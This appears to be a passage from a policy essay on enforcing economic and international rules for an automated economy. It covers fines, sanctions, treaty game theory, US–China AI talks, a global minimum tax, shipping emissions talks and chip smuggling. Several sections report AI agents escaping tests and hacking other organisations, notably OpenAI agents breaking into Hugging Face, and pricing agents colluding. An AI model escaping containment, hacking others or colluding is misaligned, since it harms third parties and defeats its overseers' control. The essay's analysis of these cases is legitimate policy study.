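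The revenue lost by waiting equals the fine when a company grows by about 30 per cent a year. An ordinary company would lose more from the fine than from waiting, but if a company that quadruples its revenue waited, it would lose revenue worth over 14 times the fine. Even though not all of that revenue is profit, the fine would still be the smaller loss unless the company kept less than about 7 per cent of it. Waiting would cost less if customers stayed with the company's older models, or if competitors had to wait as well.

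The Commission can also evaluate AI models and restrict their access to the EU market, a power it has had since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose about 3.3 per cent of its yearly revenue if it were excluded for two months, which is more than the maximum fine.

By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a fine under Article 101. The Commission sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. KultureGeek's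 *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies' answers arrived on 24 November and that no sanction had followed.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, so the case may depend on whether the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal testing.

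Older laws have led to at least one recent penalty. In July 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined the chatbot company Character.AI for privacy violations, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. The fine came 20 months after the authority opened its investigation, which is long enough for a company that doubles every six months to grow about tenfold.

### Sanctions that money cannot absorb

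A regulator can threaten to take a company's future profit as well as its past profit. The two companies in the merger example lawfully earn 1,200 a year as separate monopolies. If investors value them at ten years' profit, losing their licences to operate would cost them 12,000, thirty times the yearly gain from merging. An annual chance of detection just above one in thirty would then deter them.

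A criminal charge can ruin a company within months. Prosecutors indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in March 2002 for destroying documents about its client Enron. By the end of August, the firm of 85,000 people had stopped auditing public companies in the United States and was all but finished. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to revive it. The collapse also reduced the five largest accounting networks to four. A law meant to decentralise the economy could therefore make it more concentrated if it closed companies in the same way. A regulator might also hesitate to close a company whose AI systems ran hospitals or power stations.

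Cutting off supplies is easier to reverse. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay almost $900 million for illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the United States found that ZTE had broken the settlement and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. Without American chips and software, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. It accepted a further fine of $1 billion, a new board and compliance monitors chosen by the United States, which lifted the ban in July. The ban worked where the earlier fine had not, because ZTE had no substitute for the American parts. It ended partly because President Trump wanted a better relationship with China.

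Cloud services are easier to replace. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which it accused of failing to remove violent posts. Parler went offline but returned with another host about five weeks later. If a state ordered one cloud provider to drop a forbidden AI business, the business could likewise move to another. To stop it for longer, the order would have to bind every provider with enough chips to run it.

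Exclusion from a market works well when the company can fix the fault. Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Breaking up a merger takes longer than adding an age check, so an exclusion for violating a structural rule would probably last longer and harm customers more.

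A forced sale would restore the structure that a dispersal rule requires, but American courts have been reluctant to order one against technology companies:

- **Microsoft.** The government sued in 1998, and a judge ordered a break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and Microsoft accepted rules on its conduct instead.
- **Google.** The government sued over Google's search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He restricted exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, partly because he expected AI companies to compete with it.
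- **Meta.** The government sued in 2020 to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly at present, partly because of competition from TikTok.

Each of the two recent cases took almost five years from lawsuit to ruling, and both judges considered how the market had changed in the meantime. A cap on size would be quicker to enforce because the government would only have to prove a company's share, not define a market or prove harm.

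A company may not sell a business promptly even when a legislature directly orders it to. In April 2024 Congress told ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025 or lose access to the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump postponed enforcement for a year. A deal closed in January 2026 and gave ByteDance just under a fifth of a new American company.

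A forced sale at a fair price also does little to punish the owners. The merged monopolies would lose their extra 400 a year from then on but keep what they had already gained. If a court also took back this past profit, the penalty would only equal the gain, which deters nobody unless regulators catch every violator.

Personal penalties can be much smaller than company fines and still deter, because a manager usually receives only part of the gain. If a manager's bonus is 2 per cent of the 400 gained from a merger, he receives 8. At a detection rate of one in five, a personal penalty would have to exceed 40 to outweigh that bonus, while a company fine would have to exceed 2,000 to outweigh the full gain. Prison is also useful because an employer cannot take on the penalty for him.

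Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Investigators exposed the fraud in 2015, and in 2017 an American court sentenced one manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court convicted four other former managers in May 2025, almost ten years after the fraud was exposed.

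In an automated firm, the owner might be the only person who makes important decisions. He would then receive the whole gain and could not blame a subordinate. A law could require him to certify that the company stays within its cap, as American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Prosecutors would still be unable to reach him in a country that refused to extradite him.

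### When an AI agent breaks the rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said no human had directed them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

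California sued OpenAI under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profit from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case, and it may be hard to calculate how much profit a company makes from a careless test.

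Courts already reject the idea that an AI system can be held responsible in place of its owner. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously.

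Dividing responsibility among people is harder. If a shop's pricing agent learns to collude, the penalty could fall on the developer that trained the model, the shop that chose the instructions, or the cloud company that supplied the chips. The law could penalise whoever could have prevented the violation most easily. That is probably the developer when a fault affects every copy of a model, as in Morse's proposal, and the shop when it gave the agent an illegal aim. With an open-weight model, an investigator may be able to identify only the cloud company.

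Fining an agent would achieve nothing if it owned nothing, and if it controlled an account, its owner could replenish the funds. In Becker's model, a violator compares the gain with the possible loss. A person dislikes losing money because she could have spent it on herself, but an agent may value money only as a means to finish its task, or not at all. Shutting down one copy may not deter the others. A regulator can revoke an agent's identifier or order its developer to retrain it. Such orders prevent further violations by that agent, but penalties have to fall on a person or company with something to lose if they are to deter violations.

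An owner can avoid penalties by placing each agent in its own shell company. Suppose each shell company owns 10 and can gain 100 from a violation. Courts can collect almost nothing from it. A regulator could demand a deposit before registering an agent. If it detects one violation in five and takes both the deposit and the gain, the deposit would have to exceed 400 to make violations unprofitable. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a deposit of 400 costs an honest owner 20 a year. A large company could bear this more easily than a small one, so deposits might undermine a rule meant to keep ownership dispersed.

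Insurance would spare small firms the deposit, but it would also remove the deterrent unless insurers charged careless owners more. Some disasters are too large for any insurer or developer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. Under his rule, an escape like the one in July could be expensive even if it did little harm, but a court would have to base the amount on a guess about a disaster that didn't happen.

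### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord attaches no penalty to any of these layers. Companies also don't have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

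In Trump's AI safety pact, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official at CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The pact uses the firmer word "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards.

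The accord's defenders rely on existing laws. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage. California's lawsuit supports both sides, because the state needed no new AI law to sue but did not sue until four months after the attack. Sacks's argument is weaker for structural rules, because a company that grows past an ownership cap may not injure anyone a court could compensate.

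Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Six competitors accepted the same outline at once, whereas a legislature might have needed years to impose it. The accord allows that governments may later write its measures into law, and by then auditors would have some experience.

State law could enforce parts of it sooner. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that Illinois can too. If a company wrote the four layers into that framework as firm promises, breaking them could cost it up to $1 million in California. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the outside auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Violations would then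 be more likely to be detected, but the agency would still need a law that let it punish them.

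## Keeping states inside an agreement

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 China refused to accept a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. A company obeys a court because officials can seize its property if it refuses, but nobody can do that to a great power. An agreement on the structure of an automated economy would therefore last only while each powerful member expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

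### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have promised not to train a forbidden kind of AI model, and in each period each country chooses whether to keep the promise. The table shows what one country receives.

| | The other keeps its promise | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the promise** | R = 3 | 0 |
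| **Break the promise** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If they played only once, each would break the promise, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both would end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Repetition helps because a country can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and never cooperates again after that. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Keeping the promise pays if

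R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the payoffs above, the weight on the next period, δ, must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If a breach goes unnoticed for two periods, the violator collects T twice, so δ² must be at least 0.5, which means δ must be at least about 0.71.

| Gain from breaking the promise (T) | Breach detected after one period | Breach detected after two periods |
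|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The weight a government gives to next year depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to survive. If it values next year at 95 per cent of this year but sees a 30 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse for some other reason, the weight is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is enough if inspectors notice a breach within a year, but not if they take two.

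All this assumes that the other country can still retaliate. Suppose a breach either makes the violator permanently dominant, which is worth 10 in every later period, or leads to mutual defection, which is worth 1. If the chance of dominance is at least 2 in 9, the violator can expect at least 3 a period afterwards, as much as it would get by cooperating. It also keeps the immediate gain, so it would do better to breach the agreement however patient it is.

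### How long a lead lasts

Whether one breach could bring lasting dominance depends on how quickly others catch up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled this for a leading economy and a follower that both use AGI. The leader starts with better technology, uses it more widely and has more hardware. Left alone, these gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies the technology and the leader runs out of new uses for it. But wider use also teaches developers how to improve the technology, and better technology spreads further. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

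β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β measures how much wider use improves the technology, ρ measures how much better technology widens its use, and the two λs are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would shrink on their own. If both gaps shrink at 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are each above 0.2. If AI improves itself fast enough, the technology gap widens without any help from deployment, and the lead grows anyway.

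Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition thousands of times. The conditions for catching up held in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

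The simulation drew its parameters at random from very wide ranges, so these figures are not probabilities of what will happen. The technology gap, for example, could do anything from shrinking by itself at 30 per cent a year to growing by itself at 50 per cent. It was therefore set to grow by itself in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma does not claim that dominance would be permanent or would let the leader coerce anyone.

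The results on timing are more useful for designing an agreement. In one test the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to restrict the leader's chips, investment and research together. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the success rate with self-improving AI to about 25 per cent. An agreement should therefore treat the start of an undeclared training run as a breach, because once the model has made its owner richer, the other members may have little left to threaten it with.

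### Agreements that enforce themselves

Endless retaliation also hurts the country that retaliates. In the example, both countries receive 1 per period after a breach instead of the 3 they could have, so both would gain by forgiving and starting again. But a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty enforced only by responses its members would choose to carry out. A simplified version of his argument shows why the number may be small. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that restrains itself gives up 2.5 and provides every country, including itself, with a benefit of 1.

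- **With three members,** each receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. The country that left would get nothing, so it stays.
- **With four members,** each receives 1.5. If one left, the other three would still gain by continuing, and the country that left would receive 3 for free. So it leaves.

Membership stops at three countries, although each of the 100 would gain 97.5 if all took part. Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members mainly when countries achieve little more by cooperating than they would separately.

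AI is a more favourable case at first, because the United States and China do most of the advanced work. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. The two could therefore begin alone, but they would need most other countries to join fairly soon.

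An agreement can attract members by making it expensive to stay outside. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries without such a price. He simulated tariffs of up to 10 per cent in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, the club was unstable. With tariffs of a few per cent, it attracted most or all regions at low carbon prices, but at a carbon price of $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. A small tariff can also benefit a large importer, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there, which would give members a selfish reason to impose it.

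Tariffs of this size look weak compared with the gains from explosive growth. If a country's exports to the club are worth 20 per cent of its economy, a 5 per cent tariff costs it at most about 1 per cent of its income. If rejecting a rule on AI lets the country grow at 10 per cent a year instead of 8, it will be 1.9 per cent richer after one year and nearly 10 per cent richer after five. The tariff might persuade the country to accept a rule that costs little, such as registering chips, but not one that slows its whole economy.

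A club could also withhold something that countries need. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and can refuse that help to those that seek nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Only a few companies own the factories that make advanced chips, so an embargo could hurt more than a tariff. An embargo would work slowly, though, because a country keeps the chips it already has, and a forbidden training run may take only months.

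Chips could instead be built to enforce the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could block forbidden uses as well as record them. Two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An attempted breach would then fail at once, which would remove most of the temptation (T) without relying on anyone's willingness to punish. But whoever controls the licences that keep the chips running might use them to restrict a rival, and the design would not cover chips that countries already own.

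### Sanctions and sabotage

The best-known survey of economic sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), judged about a third of the cases since the First World War at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the demand was modest, but asking a state to give up a technology that promises economic and military superiority is far from modest. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the survey and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes, mainly because force or other causes explained many of the rest. Both counts may understate the value of sanctions, since sanctions don't have to be imposed when the threat of them works.

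An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a country continued dangerous development, members would first apply ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure, including sanctions and visa bans, and then disrupt the project if that failed. Scher and colleagues thought that a sufficiently worried coalition led by these two countries could bring in or suppress everyone else. They may be right about most countries, but the draft has no comparable remedy for a violation by the United States or China, which would have to deter each other.

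*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might restrain one another without a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

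Unlike later punishment, sabotage can prevent the gain. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent chance of permanent dominance made cooperation impossible. If rivals could stop half of all attempts at dominance, the chance would fall to 15 per cent, and patient states could sustain the agreement again.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state might not see how close its rival was, that an attack might not delay the rival for long, and that nobody had defined what would justify an attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets.

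The critics have the better argument about strikes on data centres. A state that bombs a nuclear power's territory risks nuclear war, so the threat is believable only if the danger from the AI project is worse than that risk. Threats of cyberattack are more believable, but a developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Threats of attack might delay an open race between the great powers, but they would be useless for enforcing an ownership cap, since no government would risk war because a foreign company held 12 per cent of the world's compute.

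### Which treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

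In a comparison of treaty designs, an enforcement mechanism was the only feature within the drafters' control that seemed able to make treaties more effective in fields where they had worked less well. This supports adding penalties to an AI agreement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because governments choose which treaties include penalties, and they may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. If a treaty they disliked included penalties, they might refuse to sign it.

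Trade agreements may also work because each side can easily withdraw what it gave. If one country raises its tariffs, the other can raise its own the following month. States would find a structural rule on AI easier to keep if it were tied to continuing benefits that others can withdraw, such as chips or market access, than if it were a promise of restraint alone. Two recent agreements show how much such a design can achieve when the United States objects.

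### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earn them. Countries had spent decades undercutting one another's tax rates to attract companies, so each had a reason to stay out of the agreement. The rules remove much of that reason by letting another country collect the difference when one country taxes a company's profits at less than 15 per cent.

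Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an allowance for payroll and equipment, 10 more is due. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains who collects it:

1. The low-tax country can charge the 10 itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the parent company can charge it.
3. If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can, under what is called the undertaxed profits rule.

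The company pays 15 in every case, so the low-tax country gains nothing by holding out and loses 10 in revenue. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had implemented the tax, according to GGI.

The undertaxed profits rule would also have let other countries tax American groups on profits that the United States had taxed lightly. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied such rules to American companies. In June the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. The wider group of countries adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026.

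American groups still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate, but they are exempt from the two rules that let other countries collect any shortfall. The United States instead applies its own minimum tax on foreign income. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put its rate at generally 14 per cent or more, close to the agreed 15, but the American tax averages a company's foreign income across countries. If a company earns 100 untaxed in one country and 100 taxed at 28 per cent in another, its average rate is 14 per cent and it may owe the United States nothing more. The international rules would charge 15 on the untaxed 100.

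Armitage and Perez noted that the arrangement allows, and perhaps encourages, companies to locate in the United States. The exemption has therefore given the country a small advantage in the competition for companies that the tax was meant to end. A country can also weaken a common rule without breaking any promise, by neglecting to enforce it. Armitage and Perez reported that staff numbers at the American tax authority fell by 27 per cent during 2025, from about 102,000 to 74,000.

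The agreement has survived for everyone else, and its members are still closing gaps. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) explains that in September 2026 members decided a tax will generally not count towards the 15 per cent minimum if a country charges it only when another country would otherwise collect the money. Governments have so far assessed their own laws, and the same package sets out how other members will review them.

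The minimum tax is probably the best existing model for a dispersal rule. Members could, for instance, tax a company's compute above the permitted share if its home country did not. But a country large enough to retaliate could again demand an exemption, and several of the companies most likely to exceed the permitted share are American.

### The shipping agreement

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states, regulates shipping. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set limits on the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. The charges would fund rewards for cleaner ships and help for poorer countries. The rules would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping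 emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

Shipping is a promising industry for a global rule. A ship can register in almost any country, but to earn money it has to enter foreign ports, where officials can inspect and detain it. A country that stayed outside the framework could not protect its ships from inspection or detention. Members can also amend the relevant convention by a two-thirds majority of those voting, rather than unanimously.

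The IMO's Net-Zero Framework failed before anyone could test its enforcement. Before the October 2025 vote on adopting it, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with measures that included visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists Russia, Iraq, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates among the other opponents.

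After a round of talks in September, observers still thought that at least two-thirds of the states favoured central pricing and collection, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But further talks in late November produced no agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations had begun to argue that the convention did not permit any compulsory payments.

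On 4 December 2026 the members postponed adoption again, until October 2027. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, they may replace the framework with a weaker version that introduces the limits more gradually and raises less money. They would have to approve that text in April. Since the rules take effect 16 months after adoption, no ship would have to comply before February 2029. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core design, and attributes the delay to a handful of others. Tuvalu, which is threatened by rising seas, has said it may go to the International Court of Justice.

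In both cases the United States used the methods Nordhaus recommended for building agreements to oppose an agreement. A threat of tariffs or sanctions works for whichever side has the larger market. Smaller states in a coalition could therefore impose a structural rule on one another and on weaker outsiders, but they would have great difficulty imposing one on the United States or China, so both countries would have to want the rule.

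### The American and Chinese dialogue

The US and China have so far agreed to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. Neither statement limits what a country may build or who may own it, or mentions inspections or penalties.

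China nevertheless called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, however, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, Mint reported.

An incident channel could still help to sustain a later agreement. In the repeated game, one country's mistaken belief that the other has cheated can end cooperation for good. If the chance of such a false alarm is 10 per cent each year, an agreement has about a one in three chance of lasting ten years. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a quick and credible explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. The channel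 would not stop a country that has decided to cheat.

### A world authority

One alternative to agreements that depend on states' consent is to remove the competition between states. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argued that in some circumstances only a singleton would work. He imagined software minds competing for resources. Those that gave up leisure, or replaced parts of themselves with more efficient modules, would outproduce the rest. Repeated often enough, this could leave a rich and complex world in which nobody enjoyed anything, or nobody was even conscious.

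A single country could tax or ban such changes among its own inhabitants, but it would face the handicap that Shulman later described. Bostrom added that the country might drop its restrictions well before others overtook it, because it could foresee being overtaken. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can be less productive without being overtaken.

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that ensured its own enforcement. The singleton could leave most of life alone. The alliance is closest to present proposals. If the United States and China jointly controlled the supply of AI chips and neither could break away, they would come close to a singleton in that field, although each would remain sovereign in others.

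Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considered the same competitive pressure but found three possible ways out. One is a world government. The second is for many independent actors to coordinate strongly enough that they don't need a ruler. Assadi's example is Alanya, Turkey, where in the 1970s licensed fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who stayed in a good spot would be in the next person's way, so the fishers monitored one another. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a country ignore its competitors because they could not conquer it. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's income, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery make it dangerous to attack.

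The possibility of defence weakens Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would work. A country that can protect itself cheaply can keep an ownership cap and accept being poorer, much as Shah argued against Dai. A monopoly on dangerous models would still need one of the other two solutions, because it must also bind foreign laboratories.

Assadi used the three conditions to estimate how likely competition is to decide the future. If each had an even chance of arising when the earlier ones had not, the chance that none would arise is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. For that chance to fall below 1 per cent, each condition would need a chance of nearly 80 per cent. These inputs are illustrations, and Assadi did not defend any particular figure.

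Hanson, whose growth models Shulman used, objects to trying to control how later generations develop. He thinks humanity cannot yet coordinate well enough to do this usefully, and doubts it would be worthwhile even if it could. As a warning, he points out that many people around 1900 believed the efficient scale of organisation was rising quickly and that nations which failed to centralise would be left behind. Some countries built vast systems of control on that belief, and the worst became totalitarian. Dai's argument that AI will reward giant organisations has the same form, although that does not make it false.

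Bostrom's paper partly answers the doubt about ability by pointing out that political organisation has grown in scale throughout history, from bands to states and international bodies, and that better surveillance or lie detection could make a singleton easier to form. A series of disasters might also change what governments are willing to accept. Assadi found the historical trend less convincing, since no state has ever ruled the whole world and even a world government might eventually break up. The tax and shipping negotiations support Hanson for now. Governments could not agree on a charge for ships' fuel, which would have meant giving up far less power than a world authority would require.

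The danger of tyranny has no comparable answer. Bostrom accepted that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. People can flee a national dictatorship, and other countries can outcompete or defeat it, but a singleton would by definition have removed these checks. Limiting the authority to one field, such as AI chips, would reduce the danger as long as people still did most of the work. But in an automated economy, an authority that could switch off the chips could stop nearly all production, including that of anything its opponents might use to resist it.

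## How companies escape, outlast or rewrite the rules

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing so far to a trial of a centralising rule. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China and has refused it by default. Smugglers have evaded the controls, Chinese companies have rented the chips in other countries, and Nvidia, the leading designer, has lobbied to relax the rule. This has happened even though chips are easier to track than models, which should make the rule one of the easier ones on AI to enforce.

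### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and arrived at 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The first estimate can't show how often the authorities catch smugglers, because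 its detection rate is an assumption based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second doesn't rely on that rate, so it is somewhat reassuring that the two are close. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone but thought the number could be as low as 10,000.

An ownership cap could still work if 3 per cent of the world's chips leaked, but a monopoly on dangerous models could not. That share is 660,000 H100s, 55 times as many as a developer needs for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at full speed.

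Prices give some idea of how much smugglers gain. The 2025 figure for Nvidia's B200 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The next two figures, for the newer B300, come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and the last comes from Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

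| Date | Server with eight chips | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | B300 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | About $550,000 | 5.5–6.2 |

The November figures are asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reported a warning that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

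American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, had to pay the maximum in February 2026, $252 million for shipments worth $126 million (Fortune, 2026). For a $550,000 server, the maximum would be $1.1 million. If the authorities catch one sale in four, the average fine is $275,000 per server, less than the $450,000 a smuggler could make at April's price. If the server sells for $3 million, the smuggler gains $2.45 million, so the fine would be too small even if the authorities caught every sale. Confiscation and prison therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

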